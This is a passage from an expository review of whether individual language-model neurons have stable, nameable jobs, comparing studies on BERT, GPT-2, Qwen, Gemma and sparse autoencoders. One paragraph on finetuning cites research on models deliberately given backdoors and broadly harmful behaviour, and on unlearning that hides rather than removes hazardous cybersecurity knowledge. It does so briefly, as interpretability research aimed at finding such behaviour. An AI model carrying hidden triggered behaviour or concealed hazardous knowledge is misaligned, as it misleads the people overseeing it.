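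The proposed explanation is that sentences, represented as points in a 768-dimensional space, form a separate cloud for each source. A simple linear classifier could tell the sources apart with high accuracy. A neuron corresponds to a direction in this space, and its top sentences from a given source are the points in that cloud that lie furthest along the direction. Nearby sentences tend to be about similar things, so ten sentences from the same edge of a cloud often share a theme. The furthest edge of another cloud is elsewhere in the space and has a different theme, and neither theme has to be what the direction represents.

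The researchers also checked whether any directions kept their meaning across the four sources. They took 915 tokens that were common in all four, sorted the sentences for each neuron into five bands by activation, and checked whether each token became steadily more or less frequent from one band to the next. In any one source, between 23% and 30% of neuron-token pairs showed such a trend, but only about 1.6% showed it in the same direction in all four. Chance would produce almost none, so BERT does have some directions with a stable meaning. However, most of the trends found in one source do not hold across all four.

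Annotators also contributed to the illusion. The number of patterns they reported per set ranged from 0.56 for one annotator to 1.6 for another. Some sentences were also extreme in many directions at once. For example, a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the Quora top ten for 56 neurons. The illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most extreme 10% of sentences, but anyone reading top texts should still check whether the same passages appear on other neurons' lists.

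Shone and Dunlap list this study among the reasons the field moved away from neurons, and Elhage and colleagues describe it as a warning about MLP neurons. But the "neurons" it examined were numbers in BERT's final output vector, not MLP neurons. These numbers are closer to the coordinates of a residual stream, and there is no reason to expect those to be special. This is consistent with the study's finding that random directions did just as well. The study is therefore only weak evidence that MLP neurons lack stable meanings. It is strong evidence that a neuron can't be shown to have a stable meaning just by reading the texts from one source that activate it most.

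The same thing could easily happen to an MLP neuron with several triggers of different strength. Suppose a neuron responds to three kinds of number:

| Trigger | Typical activation | Where it would top the list |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of people | 3 | Court reports |
| Amounts in recipes | 4 | Cookbooks |
| Football scores | 5 | Sports pages, and any mixture of the three |

Three researchers with three sources would write three labels, each with a consistent page of examples to support it.

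A common recommendation is to sample from text like the model's training data rather than from narrow collections. This would have shown that the court-report label was incomplete, but it wouldn't have revealed all three triggers, because the list from a mixed corpus contains only football scores. Sampling at every level of activation would help more, since counts of people and recipes would appear in the middle of the range. Most companies also don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to guess the mixture.

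People also use models on text that is rare or absent in training data. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) responds to claims from late 2026 that neurons are mostly readable. The author asks which prompts and documents those claims are based on, and lists kinds of text on which they might fail, including gibberish, made-up patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and the system prompts that developers write to set a model's behaviour. The post reports no experiments, so it doesn't show that labels do fail on such text. But labels most need to work on strange inputs if their purpose is to help people notice strange behaviour.

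To show that the people-counting label holds for other text, a researcher would have to repeat the precision and recall tests separately on sources such as news, fiction, recipes and census tables. Precision will differ between sources even if the neuron behaves identically, because it depends on how common counts of people are. The researcher should therefore compare the share of counts of people that make the neuron fire and the share of other numbers that do. If the first falls from 80% to 30% in fiction, or the second rises from 2% to 40% in recipes, the label fits the neuron less well outside the original source.

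### Other models trained from scratch

Training starts from random weights, so neuron 679 in one GPT-2 has no particular connection to neuron 679 in another, though a neuron with the same function might appear in both. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, using five copies of GPT-2 medium that differed only in their random starting weights. This is about the smallest change anyone can make to a model, so the result should be an upper estimate of how many neurons recur after larger changes.

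The method has four steps:

1. Run all five models on the same 100 million tokens and record every neuron's activations.
2. For each neuron in the first model, find the neuron in each other model whose activations correlate with it most, and average the four correlations.
3. Repeat step 2 after mixing the other models' neurons within each layer by a random rotation. This gives a baseline for how good the best match would be if single neurons had no special status.
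4. Subtract the baseline. If the difference is above 0.5, call the neuron universal.

If a neuron's best matches have correlations of 0.8, 0.7, 0.75 and 0.75, the average is 0.75. With a baseline of 0.2, the difference is 0.55 and the neuron passes. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or 1.27%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons but leave the question open. Size can't be the whole explanation, since Pythia-160M is much closer in size to GPT-2 small but has almost the same share as GPT-2 medium.

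The input to the universal neurons is usually negative and occasionally very high, so they are inactive most of the time but fire strongly when they do fire, as one would expect of neurons with a specific trigger. The input to the other neurons roughly follows a bell curve. Most universal neurons also have a clear interpretation. Many respond to one word or word fragment, and 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet have a neuron that responds to the letter and, less strongly, to tokens that begin with it. Others respond to plurals, negation, places in Canada or Japan, or medical abstracts.

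These families do not include neurons for counts of people, but the search would probably have missed them. The researchers sorted neurons with several hundred automatic tests, based mostly on spelling and grammatical tags. These tests can detect a number or a plural noun, but not whether a number counts people. The researchers say that many neurons with more abstract meanings probably remain uncategorised.

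Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the low share of universal neurons is further evidence against single neurons as the unit of analysis for most of what a model does. They may be right, but their test is strict. Suppose one model has a neuron for all counts of people, and another has four neurons that divide those counts equally between soldiers, patients, passengers and everyone else, as neurons seem to split in larger models. Each of the four fires on a quarter of the tokens that the first one fires on. For rare events, its correlation with the first neuron is then about the square root of a quarter, or 0.5. Subtracting any baseline above zero puts that below the threshold, so the first neuron would count as having no match, even though the second model has four neurons with readable labels for the same counts.

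In other cases the concept recurs in another model, but no single neuron represents it. Anthropic's one-layer SoLU model had a neuron for base64 text, with good evidence from its output weights. Bricken and colleagues found a learned feature for base64 in a one-layer model with ordinary ReLU neurons, and hoped this meant that base64 features were widespread. But the closest neuron had a correlation of only 0.18 with that feature, and it also fired on code, HTML labels and pieces of web addresses. The learned feature had a close match, with a correlation of 0.85, in a second copy of the model trained from a different random start. The label "base64" therefore held across model designs and random starts, but only for a direction spread over many neurons. The same could be true of counts of people, for which Gemma 2 2B seems to have a learned feature and nobody has reported a neuron.

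A good match between neurons in different models doesn't guarantee that the same label fits both. Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicates of universal neurons within a single model, but comparing their weights showed that few were exact copies. One explanation they consider likely is that such neurons respond to the same frequent trigger but to different rare ones. Matched neurons in different models could differ in the same way. A correlation over all tokens would hardly reveal this, because it mostly reflects frequent, strong activations.

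A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), looks at five GPT-2 models over the course of training. Universal neurons appear early and steadily increase in number, especially in deeper layers, and over 80% of them are still universal at later checkpoints. Ablating them makes the models' predictions significantly worse. These results make it more plausible that the matches reflect something the models use, but they don't show that a neuron's label stays the same during training, because a neuron and its matches could all acquire new triggers together. A trigger can grow during training, as when Cammarata's neuron moved from "iy" to "do it yourself".

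Somebody with access to the original model could start looking for the people-counting neuron in another model by correlating its activations with those of the other model's neurons. Models with different tokenizers split numbers differently, so the comparison should use the last token of each number. In gated models the sign of an activation is arbitrary, so a correlation of −0.8 is as good a match as 0.8. The best match would then have to pass the same tests as any new candidate, including sentences about nurses, parcels, dogs and companies. Without access to the original model, the search would have to rely on those tests alone.

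### The same model after finetuning

Finetuning means training a model further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions. Each neuron keeps its place in the network, so people often apply labels from one version to the other. This seems more reasonable than applying a label across unrelated models, and a case study by Shone and Dunlap in November 2026 supports it. They compared each neuron in several finetuned models with the same neuron in the base model and concluded that finetuning reuses the functions neurons had after pretraining.

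The models in the study had been deliberately given unusual behaviours. Some had a backdoor, meaning a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Others had learned broadly harmful behaviour from narrow training, or had picked up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output. Because finetuning mostly reuses existing functions rather than building new ones, labels from the base model can still help find the neurons responsible for these behaviours.

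However, a neuron can keep its function and still fire on different text after finetuning, because finetuning also changes the earlier layers that supply its input. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that finetuning on a narrow subject shifted models' activations even on the first few tokens of unrelated, random text. Adding this shift to the activations as a steering vector made the models write text resembling the finetuning data.

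A shift like this can spoil a label without touching the neuron. Take a ReLU neuron whose input is 3 on counts of people and −1 on everything else, and suppose finetuning moves the stream in a direction that adds 1.5 to the input at every token:

| | Counts of people | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Activation before finetuning | 3 | 0 |
| Activation after finetuning | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose finetuning slightly raises all of a neuron's activations. If any activation above zero counts as firing, a neuron that had perfect precision now fires on everything, but with a threshold of 1 it fires on the same text as before. Before deciding that a label has failed, the researcher should compare the neuron's activations on ordinary text in both versions of the model to see whether the whole distribution has moved. A shift that appears only in some contexts is harder to detect. For example, after finetuning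 on hospital records, a people-counting neuron might start firing on doses and room numbers, and only new test sentences about hospitals would show it.

The neuron's effect on the model's output also needs to be checked again. In the same study, Shone and Dunlap looked at models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A neuron might therefore fire as before while later layers no longer use what it adds, or use it only in certain prompts.

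The "sisters" neuron is the only candidate for counting people in Llama 3.1 8B. Its label comes from the Instruct version and its attribution score from the base version, so using them together assumes that the label holds in both. Running the same few dozen sentences through both versions would show whether the label fits either one.

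## How many neurons have one nameable job

Estimates of the share of neurons with one nameable job range from under 2% to about 90%. Researchers studied different models and defined "one job" differently. If the low estimates are right, finding the people-counting neuron was lucky, and someone could examine neurons for months without finding another that has a single job. Most neurons would be worth examining closely if the high estimates are right.

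### The counts that turned researchers away from neurons

The earliest of these figures comes from the blinded rating by Elhage and colleagues, in which a neuron passed if a rule covered at least 80% of its strongest firings. The rule could be as narrow as the word "apple" or as broad as any phrase about music. About 35% of ordinary neurons passed, compared with 60% of SoLU neurons in all but the largest model.

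The raters also judged a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU. Its result was about halfway between those of the other two 16-layer models, so SoLU itself probably caused only part of the improvement.

In this rating, 35% of the 60 ordinary neurons had a theme that a person could spot in two minutes, a higher share than their later reputation suggests. The rating was lenient because it ignored weak firings. The sample was also small, so the result is compatible with a true share anywhere between about 24% and 48%.

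The figures from 2023 were much lower. Bricken and colleagues had an annotator score neurons from a one-layer model for interpretability, and the median score was 0 out of 14. One neuron in that model fired on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. That year, OpenAI also used GPT-4 to label the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Cammarata, who started that project, now says that about 1.7% of the neurons, or roughly 5,200, were interpretable by its most generous measure.

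Both results may have been low for reasons that don't apply to neurons in general. The one-layer model had only 512 neurons for every kind of text it handled, so it's unsurprising that many had several uses. In the OpenAI project, some neurons probably failed only because GPT-4 labelled them badly, as it did with the puzzle neuron for historically inaccurate years.

### Sparse autoencoders as the alternative

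Bricken and colleagues responded by looking for better units than neurons. Their sparse autoencoder takes the list x of a layer's neuron activations and rewrites it as a sum of learned directions, each with its own strength:

```
strength of feature i:  f_i = ReLU(w_i · (x − b) + c_i)

reconstruction:         x ≈ b + f_1 × d_1 + f_2 × d_2 + …

training minimises:     squared error + λ × (f_1 + f_2 + …)
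```

Each direction d_i has length 1 and can involve any number of neurons. If it has only one non-zero entry, the feature is a single neuron. The second part of the training objective is a penalty that keeps most strengths at zero, so only a few features are active at a time. The main version in the paper learned 4,096 features from the 512 neurons, and the largest learned 131,072.

The strongest evidence for this approach in a large model comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which studied Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. On average, 100 randomly chosen features were significantly more interpretable than 100 randomly chosen neurons. In a separate sample of 50, the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts. So the poor results of 2023 weren't only due to the small size of the one-layer model. The comparison somewhat favoured the features, since they came from the residual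 stream, which combines the outputs of all earlier layers, while the neurons came from a single layer.

An autoencoder may learn a readable feature that the model doesn't use, because the penalty on total feature strength can create features. Suppose a model represents "number" and "people" as two directions at right angles, and both are present at strength 1 on the "forty" in "a crew of forty". An autoencoder with one feature for each direction needs strengths that add up to 2. A single feature halfway between them needs a strength of only √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty is smaller. If counts of people are common enough, training may produce a "counts of people" feature even though the model always treats number and people separately. The feature for quantities related to groups of people in Gemma 2 2B could have arisen this way.

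Arora and colleagues list other drawbacks. The reconstruction is never perfect, which leaves an error that nobody can interpret. Features can split into narrower ones, or fail to activate on some of their cases because other features cover them. Following a model through training also takes extra computation, because the features, unlike neurons, aren't built into the model.

Arora and colleagues also found a reason why neurons had looked worse than learned features in earlier studies of how models perform tasks. Those studies had used the individual numbers in the MLP layer's output vector, which is the sum of its neurons' contributions. That vector has no privileged basis, so there is little reason to expect its individual numbers to mean anything. When they used the neurons themselves, they needed about 100 times fewer units on the task of matching a verb to its subject. With RelP as the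 attribution method, neurons gave circuits as small as those from sparse-autoencoder features. This is good evidence that the model uses few neurons for this task, but the test didn't require anyone to name those neurons' jobs.

### The claim that networks are already clean

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field gave up on neurons too early. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles do mainly one thing, although many have minor offshoots, and that about 7% do two related things. The remaining 2 to 4% are still unexplained. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, and presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

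The Titanic neuron shows what he means by an offshoot. It activates strongly on text about the ship and weakly on related text, including stories of other voyages and mentions of period technologies such as steam engines. The Donald Trump neuron similarly activates weakly on mentions of MAGA hats and people connected with him. An automated tool had also reported unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron, but many of these turned out to be cases where the next word was "boat". The tool couldn't detect this connection because it analyzed only the text before each firing.

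Cammarata calls this general pattern "recursive generalization". A neuron starts with one trigger during training and then gains new ones, each developing from an earlier one. His main language example is the neuron that began with "iy" and ended with "do it yourself". Its first and last triggers look unrelated, but each step between them makes sense. Under superposition, by contrast, a network would combine triggers in one neuron simply because they seldom occur at the same time, so knowing one trigger would help very little in predicting the others.

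This difference affects how to test a neuron's label. If the neuron's triggers develop from one another, the label is most likely to fail on concepts close to it in meaning, so sentences about robots, companies and dogs are a sensible test. If the network combines triggers arbitrarily, another trigger could be Korean text or web requests, which only a large general corpus is likely to reveal.

Much of Cammarata's evidence comes from image models. He found almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, he found 99 to 100% of the layer's neurons easy to interpret. According to 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese trade-press account of the essay, he now thinks that the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars detects V shapes. It also responds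 to flames and to jets of water from a fireboat, while round shapes drive it in the opposite direction.

The V-shape explanation connects cats and cars, and it also covers images that the old labels didn't. For a language neuron with two puzzling triggers, researchers should likewise propose a property the triggers share, then check whether the neuron responds to text that has the property but neither trigger.

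In another experiment that 雷峰网 describes, Cammarata reduced one InceptionV1 layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the model from scratch. All ten neurons were readable but broader than before, which counts against the idea that a shortage of neurons leads to arbitrary mixtures. One covered curves and rings, and replaced ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles. The experiment directly tests what happens when a network has too few neurons, but only in one layer of an image model. It also merged curves at different angles, which have an obvious common category, and it isn't clear that Gospel authorship and nappies have one.

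Even if the 90% figure is accurate, it counts poles rather than neurons. A neuron whose positive activations respond to counts of people and whose negative activations respond to Python code would contribute two successes, though under the older way of counting it would be one polysemantic neuron. If a neuron's two poles were independent, 81% of neurons would have one main job on each side, but most of those might still have two jobs in total. There would also be many exceptions, since Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, each with two poles, and 2 to 4% of those poles is about 65,000 to 130,000.

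Cammarata doesn't defend the exact number, which he says changes with depth, the threshold for weak activations and what counts as a single thing. He says he included it because early readers felt unanchored without one. In the small samples he studied more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations.

### Sparse activity and dominant roles

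The companion paper, by Tigges and colleagues, tests three ways neurons could have been poor units of analysis. They might have no identifiable roles, their extreme activations might be too varied to summarise, or descriptions of them might fail to predict when they fire. The descriptions predicted activations fairly well, though testing them against random text limits this result. The other two results concern how many neurons matter at a time and how many roles each neuron has.

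Tigges and colleagues used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers contains many small groups of neurons called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token. A shared expert also runs on every token. In each layer, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, or prediction error, rose by 2.9%.

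This supports judging neurons mainly by their strong firings, as Cammarata does. If weak firings hardly affect predictions, it matters little that a neuron responds to several concepts when it fires weakly, as long as it responds to only one when it fires strongly. But a small average rise in loss can come from large failures on rare text. If the loss were 2.0, a rise of 2.9% would be 0.058. If all of that came from 1% of the tokens, the loss on those tokens would rise by 5.8, and the probability the model gives to the right next token would fall by a factor of about 330.

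Tigges and colleagues counted a neuron's roles by tracing which earlier components made it fire in each passage and which later components used its output. They grouped firings with similar circuits into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. The Colorado neuron is of the second kind because its tornado mode is rare. Some neurons had several important modes, and the researchers accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

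A mode isn't quite the same as a nameable concept. It groups passages that the model processes in the same way, so one mode can cover different subjects, and passages on the same subject can belong to different modes. Tigges and colleagues chose this grouping because they consider a neuron's role more important than whether its texts look alike. Having a single mode is some evidence that a label like "counts of people" is accurate, but it isn't sufficient, because the neuron might have one role, such as making "who" more likely, and still fire on many other things.

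### Larger models need a smaller share of neurons but more of them

All of the sparsity results in that paper come from one model. inneratom-ai applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models, six of them mixtures of experts. The pattern in Gemma 3, where larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, also holds in the other three families of dense models, which run all of their neurons on every token:

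| Family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers and needs about 4,600 neurons per layer at every token, or about 286,000 in total. Even if each had a perfect label, nobody could read that many labels to understand the choice of one word. This is compatible with Cammarata's estimate, which is about whether individual neurons have readable jobs, but it limits how much readable neurons could explain on their own. The 200 or so neurons that Arora and colleagues found for choosing a verb are far more manageable, but they explain one narrow choice, while inneratom-ai's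 figures cover everything the model predicts.

Tigges and colleagues left the Goodfire model's shared expert untouched, so all of its neurons stayed on. When inneratom-ai included them in the count, the same procedure kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all of the neurons together lowered this to 12%, so the model is still sparse by this measure, but less so than the original figure suggests.

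The router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert's neurons run only on the tokens that the router sends to that expert. If the router sends mostly numbers to one expert, each of its neurons will appear to respond mainly to numbers, even if it would also respond to other tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models came from sorting the tokens. Nobody has yet reported this check for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is. Cammarata's main estimate is unaffected because it comes from Qwen3-32B, a dense model with no router.

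testingthewaters, who questions whether the Goodfire results hold on unusual text, also suggests a demanding standard: an explanation of what the model is doing should tell the researcher more about its behaviour than simply reading the prompt would. A neuron that fires on "forty" in "a crew of forty" and has the label "counts of people" would add little, since anyone can see that the text counts people. It would be more useful if it fired on an ambiguous number and correctly indicated that the model was about to treat it as a count of people.

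### What remains of superposition

*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* explains that showing neurons are readable is a separate task from showing that superposition is absent. Bricken and colleagues had already trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. These models couldn't have superposition because there was no room for overlapping directions, but they still had neurons with several meanings.

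Their explanation is a short calculation. Take four equally common kinds of text, A, B, C and D, each with its own next token, and a model with one neuron that is either on or off:

| The neuron fires on | What the model has to guess | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| A only | Nothing when it is on, one of three tokens when it is off | ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82 |
| A and B | One of two tokens, whether it is on or off | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

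Training favours a neuron with two triggers because that arrangement has the lower loss. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture would never make every neuron in a language model respond to only one trigger.

But the loss would be the same if the neuron combined A with C or D instead, so the calculation doesn't predict which triggers will end up together, which is the part of the question Cammarata cares most about. A neuron that combines counts of soldiers with counts of nurses can reasonably be described as a neuron for counts of people, but one that combines counts of soldiers with Korean text has no such simple description. The calculation is therefore a good reason not to expect one narrow trigger per neuron, but it isn't evidence against broad neurons with related triggers.

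Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two camps. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a well-trained model that is near full capacity, but not among its MLP neurons. One reason is that compression is much more necessary in the stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, 458,752 neurons add their outputs to a stream of 4,096 numbers, which is 112 neurons per number. Another reason is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and correcting the resulting errors would probably not be worthwhile. She also cites a Goodfire method that divides a model's weights into components and found fewer active components than neurons in the MLP layers.

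Even if she is right, superposition could still explain some of the inconsistency in what a neuron responds to at low activations. The neuron reads from a residual stream that carries many features, and features whose directions slightly overlap with its input vectors can make it fire weakly on text unrelated to its job.

However, the SoLU work contains some evidence that ordinary models gain something from spreading features over several neurons, because SoLU models performed much worse without the extra LayerNorm. This evidence isn't decisive. Elhage and colleagues first added the LayerNorm to fix the scale of activations and make training easier, and it may have helped for those reasons too.

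### Learned features that turn out to be neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) is the most direct comparison of neurons with the features meant to replace them. It compares the features of 13 open transcoders with the neurons of the layers they imitate. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, using a few features at a time. A feature counted as a "neuron feature" if its input and output weights both closely matched those of a single neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7.

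In late layers, neuron features were a minority of the transcoders' learned features but accounted for a large share of activations. In the smallest Gemma model tested, which has one billion parameters, they made up 5.9% of late-layer features and 57.9% of activations. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37.1% and 82.8%. Transcoders are designed to replace neurons, but they often reproduced them instead. Neuron features were scarce in early layers and became common from about the middle of the model, so the result is relevant to the layers where one would look for concept neurons.

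Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained transcoders several times from different random starts to see which features reappeared. With 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in another run, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, 22,000 had a match, but only 10,500 of them were neuron features. They stress that features unrelated to a single neuron tend to be unstable. That seems right for the smaller transcoders, but about half of the stable features in the largest one were not neuron features.

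Researchers have compared how readable neurons and transcoder features are by checking whether a judge could tell one unit's firings from another's. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on the strongest firings, but noticeably worse on firings from the whole range, where a neuron's activations fell into several coherent clusters. These results fit both the optimistic and the pessimistic counts, because a researcher who reads only the texts that activate each neuron most strongly will find that most neurons appear to have one job, while one who samples at every level will find many that don't. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) had earlier reported similarly favourable results for neurons, keeping only activations above a threshold.

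Transcoders had a clear advantage on narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the unit that best detected each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The best neurons separated text with the phrase from text without it almost perfectly, with an average score of 0.988 out of 1. But the passage that made the chosen unit fire most strongly contained the phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, it contained the phrase for 20.1% of the neurons.

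The share of neurons with a nameable job is therefore a poor guide to the share of nameable concepts that have a neuron. Every neuron could have a single nameable job while most specific ideas, including most two-word phrases, had no neuron of their own. A count of people combines a number with a context, so it may be closer to a two-word phrase than to a broad topic like French text. Someone reading neurons at random in a current model should not be surprised to find one with a single nameable job, at least for strong firings, but may still need luck to find one for a concept chosen in advance.

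### Why the percentages are not comparable

The main counts differ in almost every respect that could affect the answer:

| Source | Unit counted | Firings considered | Judge | Model | What counts as one concept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | Neuron | Strongest | Some of the authors, 1 to 2 minutes per neuron | Ordinary models with 1 to 64 layers | One rule covers 80% of the firings | 33 to 35% |
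| Bricken and colleagues | Neuron | Every level above zero | A blinded annotator | One layer, 512 neurons | One label fits every level | Median of 0 out of 14 |
| OpenAI's 2023 project | Neuron | Strongest, with some random text | GPT-4 | GPT-2 XL | One label predicts the activations | 1.7% |
| Cammarata | Pole | Mainly strong | Goodfire's preliminary audits | Qwen3-32B | One main job, with related offshoots | About 90% |
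| Tigges and colleagues | Neuron | Mainly strong | Circuit tracing and clustering | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Firings with similar circuits | A majority |

No two rows share both a model and a method, so it's impossible to tell how much of the rise from 1.7% to 90% comes from cleaner models, better tools or a looser definition. Cammarata credits both newer architectures and better tools. The figures also don't show simple progress, since a third of the neurons in the first row's ordinary models passed a quick reading in 2022.

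The definition of one concept could account for a large part of the difference by itself. Take an imaginary neuron whose firings divide like this:

| What the neuron fires on | Share of strongest firings | Share of all firings |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of people | 70% | 30% |
| Counts of animals | 14% | 10% |
| Words like "attendance" and "turnout" | 12% | 25% |
| Unrelated text | 4% | 35% |

The neuron fails the 80% rule of 2022 with the label "counts of people" but passes with "counts of living things", which covers 84% of its strongest firings. A rater who didn't think of the broader label within two minutes would mark the neuron as uninterpretable. Cammarata would presumably say that it has one main job with two related offshoots. If every firing counts equally, even the broader label covers only 40%, so the neuron looks polysemantic. If it always adds "who" to the output, it would count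 as clean in Shone and Dunlap's work. They found two unrelated concepts in at most about 1% of outputs.

Each of these verdicts is valid for a different purpose. Anyone using the neuron to detect counts of people needs the strict one, because the label is wrong for 30% of even the strongest firings. The looser one is enough for judging whether the network groups things sensibly. It is misleading to support a strict label with a figure obtained under the loose definition.

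A new count could avoid most of these problems without being very large. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% claim. A random sample of 300 poles would be enough to estimate a share near 90% to within about 3.5 percentage points, if the judges agreed beforehand on which triggers count as related. The judges would also need to see firings from every level of activation, with unmarked random directions mixed in among the neurons. Annotators in the BERT study saw a pattern in 82% of the lists for random directions, so a figure of 90% for neurons would mean little unless the same judges had rated random directions too.
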